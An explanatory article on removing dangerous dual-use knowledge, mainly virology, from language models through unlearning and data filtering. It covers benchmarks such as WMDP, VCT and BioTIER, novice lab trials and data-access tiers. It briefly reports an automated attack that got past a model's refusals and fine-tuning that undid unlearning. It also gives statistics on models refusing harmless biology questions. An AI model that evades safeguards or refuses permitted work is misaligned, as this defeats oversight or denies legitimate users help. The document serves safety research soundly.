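# Separating hazardous from benign knowledge in AI models

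## What removing dangerous knowledge means and why it is hard to do cleanly

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and in doing so it picks up much of the knowledge the text contains. Some of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both beneficial work and deliberate harm. Virology helps people create vaccines but might also help someone create a pathogen, and knowledge of software flaws helps people both patch and exploit them. Developers would like to offer models that cannot help build weapons but retain knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics. They can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data or remove it from the model afterwards. Both are difficult because the dangerous knowledge is mixed in with the benign knowledge.

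Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove cleanly because of how a model learns. Training starts with an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, works out how much each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, of which a large model has many billions) contributed to the error, and adjusts them all a little. Nobody enters facts directly, but a network predicts the next word of an immunology paper better if its weights capture something of how antibodies behave, so over a vast number of adjustments they come to do so. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models acquire expertise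 in useful science and in hazardous technology in this same way, from the same web text. The trained model has no separate virology file that an engineer could delete. When researchers say that a model "knows" something, they mean that it answers questions on the subject correctly or predicts text about it well.

### Why refusals leave the knowledge in place

After this first phase, called pretraining, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. These safeguards limit what the model outputs without changing what it has stored. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges this about its own safeguards in the research post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

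Some evidence for this comes from inside the networks. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers until it stopped producing insults. The internal components that promote toxic text largely survived, but many small changes elsewhere had steered the model's activity around them. The same paper argues that networks represent toxic language and weapons knowledge differently, so this finding applies to weapons knowledge only by analogy.

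Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a more direct demonstration in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They took one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question that Yi-34B, an openly available chat model, refused to answer, and used an automated attack to get past the refusals. The attack produced the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps. Two questions are too few to show how often such attacks succeed, but a single success shows that the model had the knowledge even though it refused to answer.

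Developers now treat their models as having dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, places the model at the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but below its second. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it conservatively assumes the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons, but that the model still cannot replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. The model's safeguards also restrict some legitimate biology research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision in November to place a newer model below the second threshold too, but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

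### Filtering and unlearning

*Data filtering* means leaving chosen text out of the training data so that the model never learns the knowledge in it. *Unlearning* means changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. A developer who filters must decide what is dangerous before training, the most expensive step, and gets one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic points out that if a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs a version with advanced virology, the developer has to train a second model from the beginning. Filtering also doesn't stop someone from supplying the missing text later through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

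Unlearning modifies a model that has already been trained, which costs far less than training a new one. A company that serves its model over the internet can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers and just before the model goes into use, as Li and colleagues had in mind. The drawback is that developers have to remove hazardous knowledge without knowing exactly where in the network it is.

Unlearning was originally used for privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider this the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a definite list of records. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has no such list, only examples of the ability they want the model to lose.

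Those examples make up the *forget set*, the data that stand for the knowledge to be removed. A second collection, the *retain set*, stands for the knowledge to be kept. Barez and colleagues define the goal in these terms: the changed model should no longer show any knowledge that the forget set demonstrates, and its performance on unrelated tasks should stay as it was. A common way to pursue both aims at once is to train the model on a combined objective,

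L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where training tries to make L as small as possible. The first term shrinks as the model's handling of the forget set breaks down. The second grows whenever the model drifts from its old behaviour on the retain set, and the number α fixes how much weight that drift carries. RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, has this form. The formula makes one weakness easy to see. Benign knowledge that the retain set does not represent has no term to protect it, and whether it survives depends on how closely it resembles what the set does contain.

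### The two standard tests

To judge a removal, researchers need to measure both what the model has lost and what it has kept. They mostly measure the loss with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published along with their method. The widely used version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the project, describes another version with 4,157 questions, and scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

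The questions are proxies because a public list of questions about real weapons would itself be a hazard. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies next to it or forms a component of it. The project grades knowledge by level of hazard and tests only the middle band. Proxy questions may not track the hazardous knowledge itself, so Li and colleagues ran a check with 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on these questions before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is reassuring for biology, but the check did not cover chemistry or cybersecurity.

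A low WMDP score is also more informative than a high one. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would want, but a model that scores well may still be unable to combine isolated answers into a working plan.

MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is the usual test of what a model still knows after unlearning. Its 57 subjects cover the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and other fields, and some have a stated level, from elementary to professional. Students collected the questions by hand from freely available sources, including practice material for professional exams. The subjects include college biology, virology and computer security, which is convenient because these are close to what an unlearning method tries to remove.

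Both tests offer four answers per question, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a result near 25% is what complete ignorance looks like. It helps to read every score with this floor in mind. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology part of WMDP, which by this formula corresponds to answering about 52% of the questions without guessing. Afterwards it scored 31.2%, which corresponds to about 8%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, or from roughly 44% to 43% after conversion. The conversion is rough because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options before it guesses, but it shows the size of the change better than the raw scores do.

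The small drop in the overall MMLU score hides large losses in subjects close to the removed knowledge. If all 57 subjects count equally, a loss of 40 points in virology alone lowers the overall score by only 0.7 points. Li and colleagues found large drops in virology and computer security, while college biology and college computer science held up.

### Four ways in which the knowledge is entangled

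Researchers say that hazardous and benign knowledge are "entangled", but they mean several different things by it. A harmless example helps distinguish these meanings, in which a team uses a language model as an assistant while developing a seasonal influenza vaccine.

A team updating the influenza vaccine needs to know how the virus enters cells, which parts of its surface antibodies recognise, and why last year's vaccine works less well this year. Anyone who wanted to misuse influenza would need the same background. This overlap is a fact about biology, so no algorithm can eliminate it. A developer can only decide how much of the science to remove from a model, starting with the most specialised knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that even after careful removal, a model may reconstruct a lost capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it still has.

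The articles the team reads raise a more practical problem. One article on a vaccine candidate may report how volunteers responded, explain the laboratory methods and discuss how the virus changes over time. If a filter works on whole documents and flags a single passage, it removes the trial results too. Forget sets contain the same mixture. Li and colleagues built theirs for biology from papers in PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature that vaccine researchers use every day. Filtering by paragraph instead of by article can reduce this mixing, but it requires many more decisions, each of which can be wrong.

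Even if someone sorted all the text perfectly, the network would still store much of both kinds of knowledge in the same weights, because knowing how proteins bind to each other improves its predictions on both kinds of text. An adjustment meant for one kind of knowledge then disturbs the other. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* attributes this damage to vocabulary and reasoning that hazardous and benign tasks share, which let changes spread through common weights into legitimate science. The vaccine team would notice that the model had become unreliable about antibodies.

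This overlap belongs to a particular network, unlike the overlap in the science, so a different way of training might produce less of it. How much it matters is less clear than intuition suggests. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning algorithm but not the model, so they could not isolate the network's own contribution. Its experiments vary the model by changing how it is trained, which the paper acknowledges may also change other properties.

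The last sense of the word involves no particular fact. The team asks the model why an experiment failed, what to try next, and what twenty recent papers have in common. Someone with bad intentions could ask for the same kind of help. Only the person's purpose differs, and nothing in the weights corresponds to it. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around such cases, therefore pairs harmful uses of a concept, as the forget set, with benign uses of the same concept, as the retain set. A model succeeds if it blocks the harmful uses and preserves the benign ones. This stretches the meaning of unlearning a good deal, because a model that explains a technique in one context and withholds it in another still has the knowledge. The result is closer to a well-trained refusal than to removal.

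Anthropic leaves open the possibility that some dual-use capabilities are so bound up with general knowledge that no method will ever separate them cleanly.

### Narrow and lasting

Good removal is both selective and robust. *Selectivity* is how well the method spares everything except its target. It is best tested on adjacent domains, the benign fields closest to the target, such as introductory virology. Any benign knowledge lost is collateral damage. *Robustness* is how much effort it takes to bring the removed knowledge back. The most demanding test is relearning, in which someone trains the model further and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. If a handful of examples restores it, the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Anthropic reports that a small amount of fine-tuning undid an unlearning technique it used as a comparison.

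The central question is whether any removal can be both narrow and lasting, and there is reason to expect these two demands to conflict. The more of the surrounding science a developer spares, the more material a model, or a person who trains it further, has for rebuilding the missing knowledge. Removing more makes rebuilding harder but also removes more of the biology the vaccine team needs. The severity of the conflict will depend on which kind of entanglement dominates in a given field and on whether the developer acts before or after training.

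## Whether the danger lies in a few details or in broad competence

How much a developer has to remove depends on where the danger in a model comes from. On the *bottleneck position*, most of biology is harmless, and the danger comes from a few details and practical skills that are hard to acquire. A developer could then remove those details and leave the rest of the science intact. On the *broad-competence position*, a model is dangerous because it plans well, works out why an experiment failed and combines facts that anyone can look up. Removing a few details would then achieve little, and removing the abilities themselves would also hinder vaccine teams, which depend on them.

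### Evidence for the bottleneck position

Many states with money, scientists and full instructions did not quickly succeed in building biological weapons, which suggests that written information is not enough. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. She developed the argument in a book of the same title, drawing on archives and interviews with former weapons scientists from both countries. The programmes she describes were slow and expensive and rarely produced what their sponsors expected, however much they invested.

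Much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words. A technician may handle cells in a way that keeps them alive without realizing it. The written protocol therefore omits the technique, and a colleague can learn it only by working alongside the technician. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a Soviet weapon designed at an institute in Russia and assigned to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but took five years to achieve production. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took a further three years of experiments.

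Some of this knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, so it tends to disappear when the team splits up. How a programme is organised also matters. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, she contrasts the American programme before 1969, where knowledge moved between people, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which compartmentalised it. ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, a scholarly discussion of the book, adds that central planning and secrecy pushed Soviet staff to follow "correct" procedure and even to fake results.

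The science-studies scholar Kathleen Vogel also studied the Soviet programme. Her *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, concludes that developing a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". But her *Bioweapons proliferation* warns that existing notions of tacit knowledge are too weak to support a threat assessment or a specific policy. Predicting who lacks tacit knowledge is much harder than blaming its absence after a failure.

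The history is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, at least for large programmes working in secret, but much weaker evidence for narrow removal. A language model learns from text, so it cannot have learned directly what nobody wrote down, and a developer has nothing to delete. Removal helps only with knowledge that is written down but hard to find, such as a practical remark in an obscure paper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself recommends export controls and on-site inspections, and she argues against treating regulation as the first response to a new technology.

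### Evidence for the broad-competence position

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects anyone. Their main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, despite having no formal expertise. They also review efforts to document laboratory work on viruses, and argue that language models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. A single case chosen because the man succeeded is weak evidence of how often people fail, and explosives differ from living organisms, which handling and contamination can ruin. Still, the case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire skills from written sources.

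Other researchers expect technology to gradually lower the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, now says that language models can troubleshoot laboratory work and substitute for knowledge that once required decades of experience.

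The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, measures troubleshooting directly. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, says it has 322 questions on practical virology lab work, some with images. The questions focus on methods with dual-use potential and leave out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. In the multiple-choice format, a model must select all the correct answers, so guessing helps far less than on WMDP. For example, five statements allow 32 combinations, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time.

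SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), matched to the areas they considered their strongest. The experts had not helped write or review those questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. They averaged 22.1%, as SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports, and OpenAI's o3 model scored almost twice that on the whole test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had come close to full marks on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, though not yet on the VCT. Scores have kept rising since, and the most recent figures are in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

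| Who took the test | VCT score | Experts outperformed | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | – | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | all | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | all | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% | not given | Anthropic |

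Gaps of a few points mean little here. For example, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 59% to 55% when Anthropic updated its version of the test.

Supporters of the broad-competence position can point out that these models beat specialists at troubleshooting experiments. But the score doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. It may reason from general principles, or it may remember thousands of small practical facts that no single virologist has collected, which would explain why experts do so badly even in their own fields. Models certainly have some rare knowledge, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on another SecureBio test, which covers niche biology known to only a handful of specialists.

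Researchers also disagree about whether a written test can measure tacit knowledge at all. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the VCT among its tests of "formal and tacit" knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that troubleshooting advice from a model is still explicit information, and that a user without the relevant background cannot tell whether it is right.

Exercises with people test broad competence more directly. Anthropic had five teams plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists kept a slight edge because they noticed small technical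 points, including a trade-off missing from the model's output. With five teams the result is only suggestive, but it fits both positions, because general help from the model made up most of the gap in expertise and the rest came from details.

Results for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes from its system card, look similar. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which technical details mattered.

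### A trial with novices in a laboratory

All of this evidence about models comes from their answers and plans. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a dual-use virology workflow, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a short course on using language models but no protocols, and they had to choose the right materials themselves. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

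The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so the trial was too small for the much lower rates they observed. At the internet group's rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

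The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing outside the body), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, they pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

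The most informative results for the two positions are those on where people got stuck. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that video conveys some of what writing leaves out. On molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Some of the difficulty therefore came from errors in explicit information, which a better model could correct, and only some from the participants' lack of hands-on skill.

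The trial also shows that a model's test score is a poor guide to whether novices will succeed with its help. The AI group had access throughout to o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on the VCT. Novices may not have known what to ask, or may not have recognised bad answers. Anthropic's testers saw the same pattern with Mythos 5.1, as people who knew how to challenge its advice caught its errors while others carried them forward. Trial participants who used the models most were no more likely than others to succeed at cell culture.

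The trial does not show what later models can do. Most of it used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not measure how much models help trained scientists, who may benefit more. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project, so even a clear success would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job.

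### Which details come back with the science

Developers need to know whether a model can work out a missing detail from the science it keeps. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer deletes every article explaining why last year's influenza vaccine protects less well this year. A model that still understands antibodies and how viruses change can reconstruct the explanation, so the detail is *derivable*. The number of volunteers who developed a fever in a particular trial is *non-derivable*, because it was measured and can't be worked out from general principles.

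The bottleneck position therefore supports narrow removal only where the critical details are written down and cannot be derived from general science. A developer could then delete them, keep the surrounding biology and expect the model to become much less useful for harm. If the model could derive a detail from the remaining science, the developer would have to remove that science too. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young physicists worked out a nuclear bomb design without access to secrets, suggests that much of the necessary detail in that field was derivable. If the broad-competence position is right, deleting every rare detail would leave most of the danger in place, because the model could still plan, troubleshoot and work around the missing details.

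SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5 gives a rough idea of what narrow removal might do. The model often discussed dual-use topics in general terms but withheld practical specifics. SecureBio judged that this probably limits the help a novice gets, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from research directions and from learning where the main obstacles lie. GPT-5.5 still had the specifics and was refusing to share them, but a model without them could give the same general help. Narrow removal might therefore work better against people who lack the details than against people who can supply them.

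Whether a detail is derivable also depends on who is trying to derive it. A specialist can work out things that a student cannot, and a more capable model may work out things that an earlier one had to memorise. Experiments can recover even a non-derivable detail, so the time and resources they require also matter. A developer cannot tell whether a detail is derivable just by reading a passage, but can test this directly by withholding the detail from a capable model and seeing whether the model can reconstruct it.

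## Drawing the line within biology

A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology must first define it precisely enough for other people to sort questions and documents by the definition. Much of the research on unlearning uses the boundary that Li and colleagues drew for WMDP, which divides biology into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general biology, such as the fact that mitochondria supply a cell with energy, and a model should keep as much of this as possible. The middle level is expert-level virology, such as reverse genetics, the methods for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The highest level is knowledge of how to make a weapon. Li and colleagues test and try to remove only the middle level. They expect weapons knowledge to disappear with the expertise it depends on, so nobody has to compile the most dangerous material to remove it.

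### How WMDP chooses its questions

A question can stand in for hazardous knowledge in three ways. It can test a precursor, which a person would have to know first. Research on enhancing existing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, so removing knowledge of this research from a model should also remove much of its knowledge of how to develop them. A question can also test a neighbour, which belongs to the same topic but is less sensitive. Questions about chemical synthesis, for example, range from harmless to very dangerous, and Li and colleagues collected ones near the boundary. Finally, a question can test a component, such as one of the parts of a cyberweapon. Many components have legitimate uses, so Li and colleagues chose those that are mainly offensive. They mostly left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, because removing it would hinder beneficial work.

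Neighbour questions work as stand-ins only if unlearning spreads from one piece of knowledge to similar ones, but the same spreading damages adjacent domains.

WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories:

- dual-use virology (228 questions)
- enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233), which covers published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent
- viral vector research (228), on viruses that scientists alter to carry genes into cells
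- expanding access (135), on how people might acquire pathogens despite existing controls
- bioweapons and bioterrorism, which draws on public accounts of past attacks
- reverse genetics and easy editing

The last two categories contain the remaining 449 questions. The six categories roughly follow the stages of a weapons project, but coverage is uneven because the questions also had to be safe to publish. Li and colleagues included no questions about releasing a pathogen other than the historical ones, and they say that some areas of dual-use biology cannot appear on a public list. The categories therefore show which hazardous topics a public benchmark can cover, and these may not include the most dangerous ones.

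### Viral vectors as a contested case

Gene therapy depends on viral vectors, which are altered viruses that deliver working genes to a patient's cells. Some vaccines use the same technique. Li and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but still count vector research as removable, because they think the general public would gain little from wide access, which could also do harm. This argument depends on who needs the knowledge, so it holds up only if specialists can get that knowledge some other way. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the original model.

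Their choice responds to a real hazard. Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues (2022), in *Insidious Insights*, explain that better vectors would make gene therapy safer and more effective, but that the research may also produce insights relevant to enhancing pathogens, especially for evading the immune system. However, they associate the high potential for misuse with particular lines of work, not the whole field. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* adds that most vaccine-related work uses less concerning families of viruses. Both papers support drawing a line within the topic rather than classifying all of it as hazardous, as WMDP does.

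The main objection is that this removes much harmless medical knowledge. *The Application of DNA Viruses to Biotechnology*, a review, warns that overly restrictive rules could hold back vector research that poses no reasonable risk to the public and is crucial to new vaccines and therapies. The review is about regulating laboratories, but the concern also applies to models. For example, one WMDP question asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which anyone choosing a vector for a gene therapy would want to know.

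*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the same boundary. The researchers trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove dual-use biology, and used WMDP's biology questions to define what the models should not know. They note that attempts to define acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, and write, "We do not confront this challenge here". That is reasonable in an experiment on whether filtering works, but the results show only how well a developer can enforce a boundary, not whether the boundary is in the right place. Their test of harmless biology also leaves out virology because the subject overlaps with WMDP, so it cannot show whether introductory virology survived the filtering.

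### The check on 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested whether the public biology questions are a good proxy for the 122 they had withheld as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B's scores on the two sets were about the same before unlearning with RMU, and both fell by a similar, large amount afterwards.

This supports using WMDP as a proxy, because it suggests that unlearning publishable material also lowers a model's performance on material that nobody should publish. The evidence is limited to one small model and one unlearning method, and with only 122 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 8 percentage points either way. The two sets also came out of the same project and threat models, so the withheld questions may resemble the public ones more than they resemble real weapons knowledge. Some of the public questions are also easy to guess, and O'Brien and colleagues found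 that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. If the withheld questions have the same flaw, some of the agreement before unlearning reflects guessing.

The check gives no evidence that a developer can remove the weapons level alone. RMU lowered accuracy on both the public and the withheld questions, and it also damaged introductory knowledge of the same subject. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing. To show that the weapons level can be removed alone, researchers would need a model that fails the withheld questions but still answers the public ones and still knows introductory virology. The more closely the two scores move together, the better WMDP works as a proxy and the less reason there is to think that the levels can be separated. A more precise method might still separate them.

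### Grading data by what a model could learn from it

A newer proposal applies to the data used to train biological models, such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides this data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much a dataset would be expected to contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it. One such capability is predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Several of the same researchers, including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, also argued for data controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* (2026).

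| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
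| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Enhancement of those traits beyond known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code inside secure computing environments instead of downloading the data. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak.

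The influenza vaccine team's work shows how hard it is to keep these levels narrow. To find out why last year's vaccine protects less well, the team needs data on how the virus evades immunity. Influenza infects humans, so a literal reading puts new data of this kind in BDL-3 or higher. The team could still apply to use it, or the exception for outbreaks might cover it. If a developer used the same line to decide what a model should unlearn, the model would lack this knowledge whatever the team's purpose.

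The levels are based on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to what its training data describe. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore place the tightest controls on functional data, which link a virus's sequence to what the virus does. Two biological models whose developers excluded viral sequences did poorly on virus-related tasks, which gives the assumption some support. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generally infer function from sequence, restricting functional data will achieve less, and the levels will need revising.

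The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 are also still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, but their own definitions use the same phrase. They want an expert board to replace the phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

Nobody knows how much data the controls would affect. The paper says that the vast majority of biological data would remain unrestricted. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast asked Pannu in the episode *Bioinfohazards* whether this meant 99%, she called it "a pretty good guess" but said that no comprehensive tracking exists. She estimated that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer. Even if the 99% is right, virology is a small part of all biological data, so the remaining 1% could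 include much of what virologists use, especially as BDL-1 covers sequences from every virus that infects animals or plants. Yassif, writing for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it an open question whether controls should stop at human pathogens or extend to broader kinds of data.

### Topic, organism, function or detail

All of these schemes combine a few basic ways of drawing a line, as does *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 542 prompts that tests whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Of these prompts, 249 cover narrow topics with catastrophic potential, which *BioTIER* proposes removing from training data and having models refuse to discuss. Another 149 cover dual-use research, including general methods of virus engineering, which it proposes opening to verified scientists. The remaining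 144 are questions that a model should always answer. Within these sets, labels mark which organism a prompt concerns and how practical the request is.

Drawing the line by *topic* means removing a whole field, as WMDP does with viral vectors. This is easy to apply because papers and textbooks already sort knowledge by topic. It tends to remove too much, since most of what scientists write about a risky topic is harmless. It can also miss hazardous passages in documents on other topics.

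A line based on *organism* can follow an official list, such as the Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most strictly. Two people applying the list will usually agree, but an organism's name is a poor way to judge whether information is dangerous. The list includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, so a strict rule would remove advice on diagnosing and treating the disease. It would also miss general methods that work on many organisms. Pannu worries, for example, that a model able to design viruses that infect only bacteria could be easy to repurpose for human pathogens. Marshall and colleagues use Select Agents only as a secondary label, and wrote some prompts that name no organism so that a model cannot rely on keywords.

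Drawing the line by *function* means classifying knowledge by what it would let someone do, such as make a virus more transmissible. The Biosecurity Data Levels combine this approach with virus families, and government rules on dual-use research also use it. Function is a closer guide to danger than topic or name. But medical researchers often need to understand the same functions, so this approach can remove knowledge of immune evasion that people use to design vaccines and gene therapies. It also misses data that don't describe function but allow a capable model to work it out.

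A line drawn by *detail* keeps general explanations and removes practical instructions, which leaves the most science intact. Its main error is removing too little, because a model may derive the missing details or adapt instructions written for a harmless virus. It can also remove laboratory protocols that legitimate researchers need.

Current models differ in where they draw the line between general explanation and dangerous detail. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found that Anthropic's refused conceptual questions, as well as practical ones, more often than other developers' models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly on topics close to the boundary. Only 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts were consistently refused by every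 model.

These results concern refusals, which a developer can adjust for different users, whereas removing knowledge from a model imposes one boundary on all users. Experts may also disagree about where that boundary belongs. Fifteen specialists wrote the BioTIER prompts, and each prompt needed three rounds of review and consensus approval. Marshall and colleagues still describe the classification as partly subjective and expect some borderline cases to remain.

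## How nuclear, export and research rules drew similar lines

Governments have separated dangerous from ordinary science since the 1940s. In the United States, different rules cover nuclear secrets, exports and risky biological research. Each set of rules has to establish what makes an item dangerous, who decides, and how general science stays open. A developer sorting training text faces the same questions. A licensing officer or research funder usually knows who wants the information and why, but the developer can't learn either from a web page.

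### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act defines *Restricted Data* as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has released. This definition covers much of the nuclear field, and it applies to new information as soon as someone produces it.

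The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), narrow the category considerably. Information has to fit the definition, and its release must also pose an undue risk to defence and security. An official at the Department of Energy, the Director of the Office of Classification, considers whether the information is already widely known, whether it would significantly help another country or a terrorist group, and what the public would gain from publication. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it. The director also starts from a set of presumptions, and several of them divide a single subject in two:

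| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of production processes for nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties of materials in nuclear explosions, if mainly useful for weapon design |
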